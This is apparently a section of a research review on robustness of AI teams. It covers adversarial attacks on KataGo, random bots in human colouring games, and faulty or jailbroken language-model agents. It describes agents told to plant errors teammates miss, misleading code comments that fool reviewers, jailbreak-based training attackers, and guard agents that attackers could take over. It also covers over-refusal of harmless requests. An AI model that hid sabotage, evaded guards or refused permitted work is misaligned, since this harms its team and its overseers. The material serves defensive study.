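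In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo that had more than twice as much of this practice. They also tried two defences of their own. The first was nine rounds of a loop much like the one used for adversarial training in teams. The second replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

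Every defence failed against at least one newly trained attacker. The first two results in the table come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. "Positions searched" is roughly how many positions the defended program examined before each move.

| Defended program | Positions searched | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with the rule against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
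| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training against one weakness had left a different one open. The attacker behind the 91% result used a new trick instead of a ring. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

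After nine rounds, the program almost always beat the attackers from earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions, starting from a network that had not learned the ring attack. The new attacker learned it and won 81% of games, but only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. The 42% result came from a different attacker, which took about 26% as much computation as the defended program.

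The defences therefore made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any fixed attack took little computation. In their nine-round loop, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. They suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against a wider range. They also propose defences that keep learning after deployment.

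Later work on mixed networks looks promising but has not been tested against a newly trained attacker. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and reduced the ring attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. KataGo's patched versions also did well until someone trained a new attacker against them.

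### What carries over from Go to teams

Building a robust agent should be easier in Go than in a cooperative team, which makes the failures in Go more worrying. A team member has to rely on its teammates, so if it treats everyone as hostile, the team can lose the benefits of cooperation. A Go player can treat its opponent as hostile without this conflict, because it never has to rely on the opponent and, in principle, the best move against a clever attacker is also a good move in general.

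The win rates themselves don't carry over to teams. Human amateurs can defend against the ring attack, so every loss to it is a mistake by the program. When a team member turns hostile, the team may inevitably do worse because it has lost that member's work. To judge a hardened team, researchers need to know how well a team could have done against the same attack. Kazari and Dán estimated this by training a separate team against each test attack.

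Searching further ahead also gave KataGo some protection. Most of the trained teams described here have no equivalent defense, because they choose each action directly from their networks without searching.

The basic form of the attack works against teams. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that attackers who controlled only their own agents cut the win rate of a team of eight marines from 95% to 8%, and that of a mixed team of marines and other units from 96% to zero. Those teams had no special defence, so the results don't show how a hardened team would do. Among defences for teams, the closest parallel to Go is Xue and colleagues' message filter, which worked well until they trained the attacker against it.

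### Testing a hardened team

To test a hardened team fairly, researchers should compare it with an ordinary team and a team trained with random disturbances, giving all three the same amount of training and tuning. They should choose settings and saved versions using one set of disturbances and report results on another, because otherwise some of the reported gain will come from lucky selection.

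Tests should include false observations, altered actions and changes to the environment, affecting one agent in some tests and all agents in others. If the agents exchange messages, tests should also include false messages. Researchers should report the worst result alongside the average, and test recovery separately. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, two drones coped fairly well with extra obstacles. But when they started close to their target after a disturbance, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and neither could then hold its position accurately.

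The most important step is to freeze the finished team and train several new attackers against it from different starting points, rather than reusing attackers from the team's own training. With a single attacker, it is hard to tell a strong defence from a failed attempt. Three of Tseng and colleagues' intermediate programs seemed to resist attack, but the final attacker beat them all, so the attackers trained against those programs had probably just become stuck.

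Researchers should also report how much computation each attacker used and whether it was still improving when training stopped. An attack that takes 5% as much computation as the team's own training is a more practical threat than one that takes ten times as much. If every attacker fails, the result shows only that this amount of effort was not enough.

A hardened team also needs testing when nobody is attacking it, and an average win rate is not enough. A team that wins 98% of its battles may still lose nearly every time from certain starting positions. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes DisQ, a method for finding such positions in teams that use Q-learning, which takes little computation. Because the agents share a reward, they should roughly agree on how much reward to expect. If one agent expects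 100 from a starting position and another expects 20, DisQ selects that position for a full test.

Gross and colleagues count an episode as a failure when its reward falls far below the team's normal range, for example more than two standard deviations below the mean. In most of their configurations, across four environments, DisQ exposed more failures than random testing or a search that evolved harder starting positions. DisQ checks only the start of an episode, so it misses disagreements that develop later. A low reward also doesn't prove that the agents failed to coordinate, because one of them may have played badly.

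## Can a disruptive agent improve a team while it is part of it?

A team can fail even when all its agents are loyal, so a disruptive member might help by forcing the team out of an unproductive pattern. Unlike the adversary in adversarial training, this member would stay while the team works. The clearest evidence that such a member can help comes from an experiment with people.

### Random bots in a colouring game

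Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online for 230 games. Each game had a network of 20 linked positions, and each player chose one of three colours for their own position. The group succeeded when no two linked positions had the same colour. Players saw only their own and their neighbours' colours. They had five minutes and earned more the sooner the group finished.

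In 180 of the games, three simple programs, or bots, replaced three of the people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot picked the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, except that some bots picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis placed the bots in the positions with the most links, in those with the fewest, or at random.

Bots that acted randomly 10% of the time and held the best-connected positions cut the median time by 55.6% compared with all-human groups. None of the other eight combinations clearly beat those groups. The table shows the results for the central positions, along with 20 games in which three positions kept fixed colours taken from a known solution.

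| Group | Solved within five minutes | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 20 of 30 | 232.4 s |
| Central bots, no randomness | 12 of 20 | 170.6 s |
| Central bots, 10% randomness | 17 of 20 | 103.1 s |
| Central bots, 30% randomness | 10 of 20 | 298.1 s |
| Three fixed colours from a known solution | 18 of 20 | 133.1 s |

The slightly random bots did about as well as the fixed colours, although they knew nothing about the network beyond their own neighbours.

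The improvement in time had a p-value of 0.015. With nine combinations to compare, the strictest correction for multiple tests would require a value below about 0.0056. The p-value fell to 0.005 when Shirado and Christakis adjusted for how hard each network was to solve. The evidence is therefore reasonably good, but it rests on 20 games. Some of the gain may also come from replacing three people with reliable programs, since groups with central bots that were never random had a shorter median time too. Comparing only groups with bots avoids this problem. Across all 180 such games, groups whose bots were 10% random were about 1.7 times as likely to finish at any given moment as groups whose bots were never random.

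### How a random move breaks a deadlock

In the games without bots, groups often got stuck with a clash that no player could fix alone. Each player already had the colour that clashed least, so any change would make things worse for that player. Mathematicians call this a local minimum, a state that any small change makes worse even though a better one exists.

*Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) studied a simpler version with two colours and no people. The smallest network that can get stuck has six agents. Two of them, A and B, are linked to each other, and each also has two outer neighbours with no other links. Suppose A and B are both black, so they clash, and the outer agents are all white. If B turned white, it would stop clashing with A but start clashing with its two outer neighbours, so it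 stays black. A stays black for the same reason, and the outer agents have no clash to fix. Turning B white and its outer neighbours black would remove every clash.

Suppose B turns white at random, which raises the number of clashes from one to two. If one of B's outer neighbours acts next, it turns black to avoid clashing with B. B would now have two clashes as black and one as white, so it stays white. The other outer neighbour then turns black too, and no clashes remain. If B acts before either of these neighbours, it turns back to black and the team has to wait for another random move.

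Without randomness, this network gets stuck from 29 in 120 random starts, or about 24%. If a share $\rho$ of the agents sometimes act randomly whether or not they have a clash, the probability of staying stuck falls to about

$$\frac{29}{120}(1-\rho)^6,$$

because any of the six agents can break the deadlock. If agents act randomly only when they have a clash, only A and B can break it, and the exponent falls from 6 to 2. With $\rho = 0.15$, the share of bots in the human experiment, the first rule leaves about 9% of networks stuck and the second about 17%.

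Jones and colleagues found that, in larger networks, the purely greedy rule, under which agents always minimise their clashes, reduced clashes fastest at first. Networks with random agents did better only later. With too much randomness, a network never settled, because some agent was always picking a wrong colour. In networks where agents had about 20 neighbours each, agents that made random moves regardless of clashes only hindered the others. A more selective rule worked best when nearly every agent used it. Under this rule, an agent made a random move only if it had a clash it couldn't fix and none of its neighbours had just changed colour. The analysis covers only two colours, and Jones and colleagues warn that a third makes deadlocks much more complicated.

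The human games had the same trade-off. Central bots without randomness reduced the number of clashes but made deadlocks last longer, and bots with 30% randomness did the reverse. Only bots with 10% randomness reduced both. They also made well-connected players more willing to make a move that looked wrong, and players at the edge of the network steadier. As a result, deadlocks ended sooner even between people who had no link to a bot. Players were less satisfied with their neighbours the more randomly the bots behaved. In a follow-up with 340 more people who knew which players were bots, the benefit did not change significantly.

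These bots worked toward the same result as everyone else and made the sensible move at least 90% of the time, so they were hardly adversaries.

### Faulty agents in six language-model teams

Faulty language-model agents are a harder test, because their errors can end up in the team's answer. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems with three kinds of structure:

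- In the linear systems, MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, each agent passes its work to the next.
- In the flat systems, Camel and SPP, all the agents talk to each other as equals.
- In the hierarchical systems, MAD and AgentVerse, some agents discuss the task and a higher-level agent directs or judges them. MAD has two debaters and a judge.

The four tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare, where the goal was to agree with human judges. Self-collaboration and SPP were tested only on the programming problems.

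Huang and colleagues introduced errors in two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's instructions so that the agent still does its job but makes mistakes its teammates are unlikely to notice. AutoInject alters the agent's outgoing messages instead of its instructions, replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The table gives average scores out of 100, with GPT-3.5 first and GPT-4o second.

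| Structure | No faulty agent | AutoTransform | AutoInject | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55.6 / 67.2 | 38.2 / 30.1 | 38.3 / 44.1 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 54.4 / 67.5 | 43.9 / 56.9 | 40.3 / 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 / 67.8 | 46.6 / 60.8 | 48.1 / 64.0 | 5.5 |

The drops are in points, although the paper's abstract gives them as percentages. Programming scores fell most, by an average of 22.6 points, followed by arithmetic (9.9), comparing answers (5.4) and translation (4.7). A faulty member usually lowered a team's score by more than teamwork had raised it. GPT-3.5 teams averaged 52.8 across the tasks, compared with 48.0 for a single agent, but fell to about 43.5 with a faulty member.

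Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. That is plausible, but there were only two systems of each kind, and the faulty agents didn't have the same job in each. In MAD, the faulty agent was one of two debaters working on the same question. In the linear systems, it was the only programmer, so its teammates had no other version to choose from. Having a second agent do the same work may therefore matter as much as having a higher-level agent.

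In further tests with Llama 3.1 70B, hierarchical systems again lost least. Linear systems lost more than flat ones under AutoTransform (61.9 points against 37.8) but less under AutoInject (35.1 against 40.2). Hierarchies are also vulnerable at the top. AgentVerse scored 16 on arithmetic questions when AutoTransform corrupted only the agent that solved them, and 2 when it also corrupted the agent that planned the work.

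### Why would an error help?

Although the errors lowered scores on average, some teams scored higher with them. The largest gain Huang and colleagues report is 12.1%, for MAD using GPT-3.5 to compare chatbot answers. With GPT-4o, the largest gain was 4.2%, for MAD in programming. They propose two explanations for these gains.

One way an added error can help is by prompting double checking. When the error is obvious, a teammate asks for a correction, and the agent that rewrites the work may fix older mistakes at the same time. In the paper's example, Camel's agents wrote a program to return the $n$th number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The sequence was meant to begin 1, 1, but the program returned 0 for the first number. In the lines just below, AutoInject then replaced the case for the second number with one for the third. Another agent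 noticed the new error and asked for a correction, without mentioning the old one. When the first agent rewrote that part, it corrected both.

Huang and colleagues also propose divergent thinking as an explanation, mainly for MAD, the system that benefited most often. All the agents in these systems run on the same model, so they tend to have the same ideas and can keep repeating them in a debate. A large error can move the conversation in a new direction, much as a random colour change breaks a deadlock.

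Both explanations require the team to notice that something is wrong, and some of the programming results fit that. In one test, AutoInject altered a fifth of the faulty agent's messages. When it raised the share of wrong lines in those messages from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did slightly better, probably because the errors were harder to miss. MAD also solved more problems with injected syntax errors (67.1%) than with no errors (62.2%). It solved only 53.7% when the injected code was valid but did the wrong thing.

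An error that the team overlooks has no such benefit. In another example, a program was supposed to report when a bank balance fell below zero, but it always returned "false". The reviewing agent caught the bug, but it approved the program when a comment on the faulty line claimed that the bug had been fixed. Similar comments misled all six systems.

### How strong is the evidence that errors helped?

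The gains depended heavily on the method used to introduce errors. Each method was tested on 36 combinations of task, system and model, with six systems on the programming task, four on each of the other three tasks, and two models for each system. AutoInject raised the score in ten combinations, while AutoTransform, whose agents were instructed to hide their errors, raised it in one. None of these gains came from a linear system.

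Eight of AutoInject's ten gains were in translation and in comparing answers, where errors did little harm on average. With GPT-4o, for example, the average translation score was 71.2 without errors and 71.1 with them. When the average effect is close to zero, some systems will score slightly higher by chance and others slightly lower.

The largest gain, 12.1%, is also smaller than it sounds, because it must be relative to the original score. With 80 pairs of answers, each pair counts for 1.25 percentage points, and no whole number of pairs adds up to 12.1 points. The team most likely went from 33 correct answers to 37. Even if the errors made none of the original 33 answers wrong, chance alone would change four answers all in the same direction about one time in eight. This was also the best of 72 results. The arithmetic task, where MAD with GPT-3.5 also improved, had only 50 questions.

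In the Fibonacci case, an injected error led the team to a correct program, but the error may not have been necessary. Asking the first agent to check its work again might have had the same effect. Comparing teams that receive an error with teams that receive only a request to check would test this.

It is hard to predict how newer models would change the results. Better models should catch more errors, which would favour double checking, but they may also be better at hiding errors. AutoTransform lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 teams by 11.4 points on average and those of GPT-4o teams by 18.2. Huang and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 often strayed from its instructions to make mistakes, while GPT-4o followed them.

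### Challengers and inspectors

A team can also get extra checking without a faulty agent. Huang and colleagues tested two ways to add it. The Challenger is an added instruction that tells every agent to question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects any errors in it before passing it on.

In programming, Self-collaboration solved 76.2% of problems when no errors were introduced and 43.3% under AutoTransform. Adding the Challenger raised the AutoTransform score to 70.7%, adding the Inspector raised it to 74.4%, and adding both raised it to 75.0%. Together they recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or the 96.4% that Huang and colleagues report. Under AutoInject, they recovered about 93% of the loss.

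The 96.4% is the best result for one system on one task. In the slides for their conference talk, Huang and colleagues claim only that the defences recover "partial performance". The Inspector also must be honest and see every message, so an attacker who controlled it would control the whole conversation. The faulty agents had no information about either defence and did not try to evade it.

Without any faulty agent, the combination raised Self-collaboration's score by only 0.6 points, or about one problem in 164. The extra checking was therefore good at removing planted errors but found few of the team's own. But Self-collaboration is one of the systems that never gained from errors injected at the standard rate, so this result doesn't rule out a larger benefit for a debate system such as MAD.

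### Assigned and sincere dissent

Organisations have long used a milder form of disruption, the devil's advocate, who is assigned to argue against whatever the group prefers. The usual objection is that the dissent is insincere. According to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people in this role can struggle to argue for views they do not hold, and their arguments may be superficial or unpersuasive. Someone who really disagrees usually has a reason, which may be a fact the others don't know.

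A language model can play the dissenter without the embarrassment a person might feel. In an extreme version of the role, *RedDebate* (2025) includes a "Devil" agent instructed to reject its targets' answers whether or not they are correct. *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives its dissenter, the Catfish Agent, a more careful role in teams that answer medical questions. The agent watches for agreement without proper discussion, then asks about missing evidence or alternative diagnoses, mildly at first and more forcefully when the others have agreed quickly and uncritically.

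With GPT-4o on a set of hard exam questions, accuracy was 36% without the Catfish Agent and 50% with it. A version of the agent that did not adjust its tone scored 45%, which suggests tone matters, but a five-point difference on a small test could be chance. On questions of medium difficulty, the other agents said nothing before the final answer in 21 of 34 cases without the Catfish Agent and in 6 of 35 with it.

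It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from dissent itself. The Catfish Agent adds another reviewer and more discussion, both of which could help even if the reviewer were agreeable. AFlow, which automatically searches for a good way to organise the work and has no assigned dissenter, scored 48% on the same questions with the same model. On another set of questions, AFlow scored 38.4% and Wang and colleagues' team scored 28.8%.

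### When honest disagreement stays hidden

Sincere dissent matters most when the agents know different things. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks in which each agent knows something the others don't. In one, four agents must choose where to send the residents of a town that is being evacuated. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails, which makes a hill look like a poor choice. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to the west, and another knows that a dam is about to release water, which together rule out the bridge. The other two hold facts that together rule out the tunnel to the east. The agents can see that the hill is the right choice only if they pool what they know.

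Across 15 models, teams chose correctly after discussion 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a fact once somebody mentioned it, but they tended to settle on what everyone already knew. Groups of people had the same problem in three of the tasks, though less severely. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts.

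Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a simple model of when a correct minority can win over a team. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability $c$. If it does, it also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability $a$. When agents state their views openly, others may reconsider, and $\gamma$ measures how much more often reconsidering leads to the right answer than away from it. If almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the small correct minority by about

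$$1 - c\,a + (1-c)\,\gamma.$$

The minority grows only if $c$ is below the critical value

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the critical value is about 0.55. The minority grows by 16% per round if agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% per round if they hide it 70% of the time.

To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues compared the answers agents gave the team with the answers they gave when told that nobody would see them. They tested nine models under different instructions. Agents instructed to answer honestly hid their disagreement less and gained more from discussion, while instructions to value cohesion had the opposite effect. In a follow-up with four models, forcing every agent to follow the majority removed almost all the benefit of discussion. Forcing every agent to speak its mind helped only GPT-4o mini,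 the one model whose public and private answers had differed much.

Models that reason at length before answering stated their disagreement more often, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily and mainly shared evidence for their own choice. Turning off the reasoning made discussion more useful. On one set of questions, $\gamma$ was negative, meaning that agents who reconsidered moved away from the right answer more often than towards it. More open disagreement can't be expected to help a team in that situation.

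An agent that gives in to the majority may still keep part of its original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents stating the majority's answer still represented the premise of their original answer internally, though this doesn't prove that they believed it. A small change in the set-up can also determine whether an agent gives in. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. A unanimous vote may therefore reflect the format of the discussion more than the evidence.

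These hidden disagreements harm the team because an agent rarely corrects a team that has already agreed on something false. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents who began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Teams reversed a wrong consensus less often, but these reversals contributed most to the debate's accuracy.

### What separates useful disruption from sabotage

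A random bot picks moves without regard to whether they help or hurt the team. It improves a stuck team because almost any change is better than none, and the other players quickly repair the bad moves. Random disturbances can help in training too, but an adversary with the same moves available can look for the most harmful one each time, and the worst move is never better for the team than the average one. In the colouring game, a hostile bot could copy a neighbour's colour whenever the group came close to finishing.

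An error's effect on a team depends on whether teammates notice it. Suppose that an error raises the team's chance of success by 5 percentage points if someone notices it and lowers that chance by 40 points if nobody does. The team then gains on average only if it notices more than 89% of errors. A clumsy agent might make errors that obvious, but an agent that wants to do harm will make errors that teammates miss, as the agents in AutoTransform were instructed to do.

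An honest dissenter can be wrong too, but it contributes evidence and can change its mind when others have better evidence. Its disagreement is useful as long as the discussion favours the truth, which in Mansuri and colleagues' model means that $\gamma$ is positive. A persuasive adversary lowers $\gamma$ by giving agents plausible reasons to abandon correct answers, as the hostile debater did in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*. If it succeeds often enough, each further round of discussion makes the team worse.

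An adversary may still help a team by accident, as happened with some poorly trained teams in *Finding the Weakest Link*. An operator can't count on this, since a better attacker would choose more harmful actions. It is safer to add the useful part of the disruption on purpose, such as a few random moves, a second check or an instruction to report disagreement, and compare the team's results with and without it.

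## Does training against attackers work for teams of language-model agents?

The Challenger and the Inspector limit the damage from faulty agents without changing the models the agents run on. Engineers can also retrain those models against an attacker, as they do with StarCraft teams. With language models, the attacker writes text, such as a harmful request disguised as part of a story, and an agent's action is its whole reply. There is no game score, so another language model often has to judge whether a reply is harmful.

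Training also has to reward the agents both for staying safe and for completing the task, because a team could make itself perfectly safe by refusing every request.

### Attackers and agents that learn together

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvEvo-MARL*, trained teams of three agents this way. The agents ran Qwen2.5, an open model, in versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and each agent had its own copy to train. The training went as follows:

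1. Collect 1,000 harmful requests from public datasets and rewrite them with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. A reasoning model adds an explanation of how to build each disguise. About 4,000 examples remain after filtering.
2. Train the attackers to imitate these examples, so that they don't begin with useless attacks.
3. Let the attackers write new versions of the prompts and use them on the team while it works on maths problems.
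4. Score the replies, update both sides, and return to step 3.

Each defending agent $k$ receives the reward

$$R_k = \alpha_s\, s + \beta_t\, t + \gamma_f\, f.$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a safe output and −1 for a harmful one, $t$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $f$ is a small bonus for using the right format. Attackers get $\gamma_f f - \alpha_s s$, so they gain when the team's final output is harmful. Defenders' scores depend on their own replies as well as the final output. Otherwise an agent that wrote something harmful would be rewarded whenever its teammates made the final output safe.

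Safety has twice the weight of the task in the first half of training ($\alpha_s = 1$, $\beta_t = 0.5$), and the weights swap in the second half. Leaving format aside, a safe reply that fails the task earns 0.5 at first, and a harmful reply that completes it earns −0.5. After the swap, the safe failure earns −0.5 and the harmful success earns 0.5. The later weights discourage agents from refusing whenever they are in doubt, but they also reward an agent that solves the problem while going along with an attack.

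The learning algorithm, REINFORCE++, makes a reply more likely if its reward was above a baseline and less likely if it was below. In AdvEvo-MARL the baseline is the average reward of the agent's own side. If three defenders receive 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, the average is 0.83, so the first two are 0.67 above it and the third is 1.33 below. Taken literally, the published formula gives the defenders no learning signal when all three do equally badly, because each is exactly average. The attackers all receive the same reward apart from the format bonus, so they could learn only from differences in that bonus. The actual program probably averages over several episodes.

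Pan and colleagues found that the shared baseline made training steadier. Without it, performance got worse late in training and the defenders' replies shrank by about 13% over the last 50 steps, which the researchers interpret as excessive caution.

### How the trained teams compare with a guard

Pan and colleagues tested the finished teams against three attacks. NetSafe gives one randomly chosen agent a malicious character. AutoInject inserts harmful prompts into the agents' messages, whereas Huang and colleagues used it to plant errors. UserHijack inserts harmful prompts into the user's instructions. Pan and colleagues ran AutoInject and UserHijack each on questions in maths, science and programming, which, with the single NetSafe test, makes seven tests for each topology.

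An attack succeeded if the team's final output was harmful. The table shows the average of the seven published success rates, with the 3-billion-parameter teams first and the 7-billion-parameter teams second.

| Defence | Chain | Tree | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% / 18.5% | 24.2% / 28.4% | 30.8% / 30.8% |
| Challenger | 17.3% / 13.2% | 16.7% / 22.7% | 21.1% / 22.1% |
| Inspector | 7.4% / 4.8% | 8.1% / 6.3% | 8.0% / 8.6% |
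| AdvEvo-MARL | 4.9% / 2.1% | 3.8% / 2.8% | 7.6% / 6.3% |

Training did better than the Inspector in 37 of the 42 comparisons between teams of the same size, worse in four, and equally well in one. But the Inspector achieved most of the same reduction in successful attacks. Averaged over all topologies, it cut the attack success rate against the larger teams from 25.9% to 6.6%, and training cut it to 3.7%. Individual results are less reliable than these averages, because the maths test has only 60 questions, so one more successful attack raises the rate by 1.7 points. A few published rates, such as 6.73%, also don't match any whole number of questions.

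Pan and colleagues object that a guard adds overhead and leaves the whole team exposed if an attacker takes it over. Those are good reasons to want safer agents, but their experiments don't include an attack on the Inspector. They also don't test a guard trained for as long as the team, or a trained team with an Inspector added. The choice of model mattered about as much as the defence. With no added protection, a team of GPT-4o-mini agents had an average attack success rate of 2.5% in the same tests, lower than that of either trained team.

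A guard may also need to keep learning. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) introduces a guard for language-model teams that adapts during use. In the paper's own tests, each of eight new attacks lowered the team's defence score by only 1.5 to 2.5 points, and the score recovered within five to eight rounds. For a team protected by *INFA-Guard* (2026), which did not adapt, the score (here the accuracy of the team's majority vote) fell from 92.5% to 51.8% as the attacks changed. AdvEvo-MARL's agents stop learning when training ends, so new attacks could weaken their protection in the same way.

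### A safe answer can hide unsafe agents

Agents can behave unsafely even when the team's final output is harmless, so Pan and colleagues also measured contagion, the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point. In the fully connected 7-billion-parameter team, contagion averaged 27% after training, although only 6.3% of attacks led to a harmful final output. Contagion was 33% with the Inspector and 50% with no defence. They claim that the trained teams kept contagion below 35% in every setting, but their table has six values above that, the largest 50.4%.

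This gap matters most for agents that can use tools, because teammates can remove a harmful paragraph before the user sees it but can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

### Were the attackers in the tests new?

The test attacks differed from those in training, but they were fixed. The prompts for AutoInject and UserHijack came from 300 published jailbreak examples, and NetSafe used its own standard set. Pan and colleagues also took their training requests from public collections, which they don't name, so some of the test requests may have appeared in training. They did not train a new attacker against the finished team, the step that exposed weaknesses in every hardened Go program, so their results are evidence of protection only against known attacks.

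Teams resisted attacks better after training against attackers that kept learning than after training against a fixed list of prompts. The NetSafe attack succeeded about 12 percentage points less often, though the difference was marginal for the other two attacks. Training the three agents together also beat training them separately by about 12 points under NetSafe. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) found a similar effect with a single defending model, where attacks succeeded 12.8% more often if the attacker had stopped learning during training.

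A learning attacker can still become repetitive. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) updated an attacker and a single defender in turn, and the attacks tended to become less varied. *DACE* (2026) describes the same problem and adds that defenders forget how to handle earlier attacks. ROMANCE keeps an archive of old attackers for this reason.

Pan and colleagues report that their attackers' prompts became more varied towards the end of training, but their measure compares new prompts only with the original ones, so an attacker that kept repeating one new trick could also score highly. *GPT-Red* (2026) addressed variety more directly by training an attacker against several different defending models at once, and found that this made its attacks more diverse. A team could provide this variety of defenders itself if its members ran different models, but Pan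 and colleagues' agents all started from Qwen2.5.

Their attackers also write only prompts. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains a single agent, the attacker invents the user's request, the available tools and what those tools return. A team trained against such an attacker would also practice handling planted documents and web pages.

### What happened to accuracy and caution

Safety training did little harm to accuracy on ordinary tasks. The 7-billion-parameter team improved on all three sets of questions, and the smaller team lost at most 3 percentage points. The largest gain was 3.67 points, which would be about two questions on the maths test.

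The attackers may not have caused the gain. During training, the agents worked on 4,000 maths problems and earned a reward for each correct answer, which could have improved their reasoning even without attacks. Pan and colleagues don't compare them with a team that had the same practice without attackers. But teams that faced learning attackers scored up to 4 points higher than teams that faced fixed prompts, so the type of attacker may have made some difference.

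*Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the method, has the same limitation. It kept the attackers out of the reinforcement learning and produced new attacks by randomly changing and recombining prompts and keeping those that worked. With 1.5-billion-parameter agents, training lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 69% to 48%, counting only requests that had already fooled a weak agent at the start of the chain. The rate for an untrained team of 7-billion-parameter agents was lower still, at 36%. Training also raised the number of maths problems the smaller agents solved from 43 to 48 out of 100.

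A team can do well on maths and still be too cautious, refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Pan and colleagues report no test for such refusals in either study. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* measured them for its single defender, which wrongly refused requests less often than models protected by two other methods. However, the undefended model was slightly better on some measures of usefulness.

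Wrongful refusals could add up in a team. If three agents work in a chain, each independently refuses 5% of harmless requests, and any refusal stops the work, the team fails on about 14% of those requests.

### Designing a team that tolerates failures

Engineers can also change how the team is organised without changing the models. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose who sends messages to whom and write separate instructions for each agent. Their teams have 10 to 20 agents. Each agent answers a question, revises its answer twice after seeing the answers of the teammates who message it, and then votes.

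The disturbance is random failure. In each round, every agent has a probability $p$ of giving a random answer. If $F(p)$ is the team's accuracy at that error rate, Zhou and colleagues define its resilience as

$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)} \int_0^1 F(p)\, dp.$$

$R$ is the team's average accuracy over all error rates divided by its accuracy without errors. In Li and colleagues' terms, it measures robustness, because the failures continue throughout. A team can have a higher $R$ than another even if it is less accurate both with and without errors. For example, a team that scores 80% without errors and 60% on average has an $R$ of 0.75, while one that scores 50% and 40% has an $R$ of 0.80.

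Testing one team of ten agents on maths problems at several error rates can take hours, so Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to predict the results. They trained it on 80% of 7,936 examples, and it was right on 86% of the rest. They used its predictions as a reward to train a language model that designs topologies. This model has to stay within a fixed number of agents and links, since adding either raises resilience but also takes more computation.

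To revise the agents' instructions, Zhou and colleagues next run the team on 32 practice questions and pick out cases where an agent corrects its answer after reading its teammates' replies, or gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. GPT-4o-mini then rewrites each agent's instructions using these cases and the instructions of neighbouring agents. One maths agent's new instructions told it to look for valid insights in the others' answers while staying wary of misleading information.

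ResMAS had the highest resilience in all 27 combinations of task, team size and number of links. Its lead over the best of four other methods was mostly small, ranging from 0.002 to 0.091 and averaging 0.027, and those methods were designed to improve accuracy, not resilience. Resilience fell when Zhou and colleagues removed either the designed topology or the new instructions. The topology designer also worked for a programming task it had not been trained on and for teams running two other models, though each needed new instructions.

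The method slightly lowers performance when there are no attackers. When Zhou and colleagues optimised maths teams for accuracy instead, accuracy rose and resilience fell slightly. Training the designer took 12 hours on eight data-centre GPUs but is needed only once, and writing the instructions for a new team cost less than a dollar.

### Random failures are easier than attacks

Zhou and colleagues trained and tested ResMAS on the same kind of random failure, never against an attacker, and did not compare it with a filter. A vote can often discard random wrong answers because they rarely agree, but several hijacked agents can all defend the same wrong answer.

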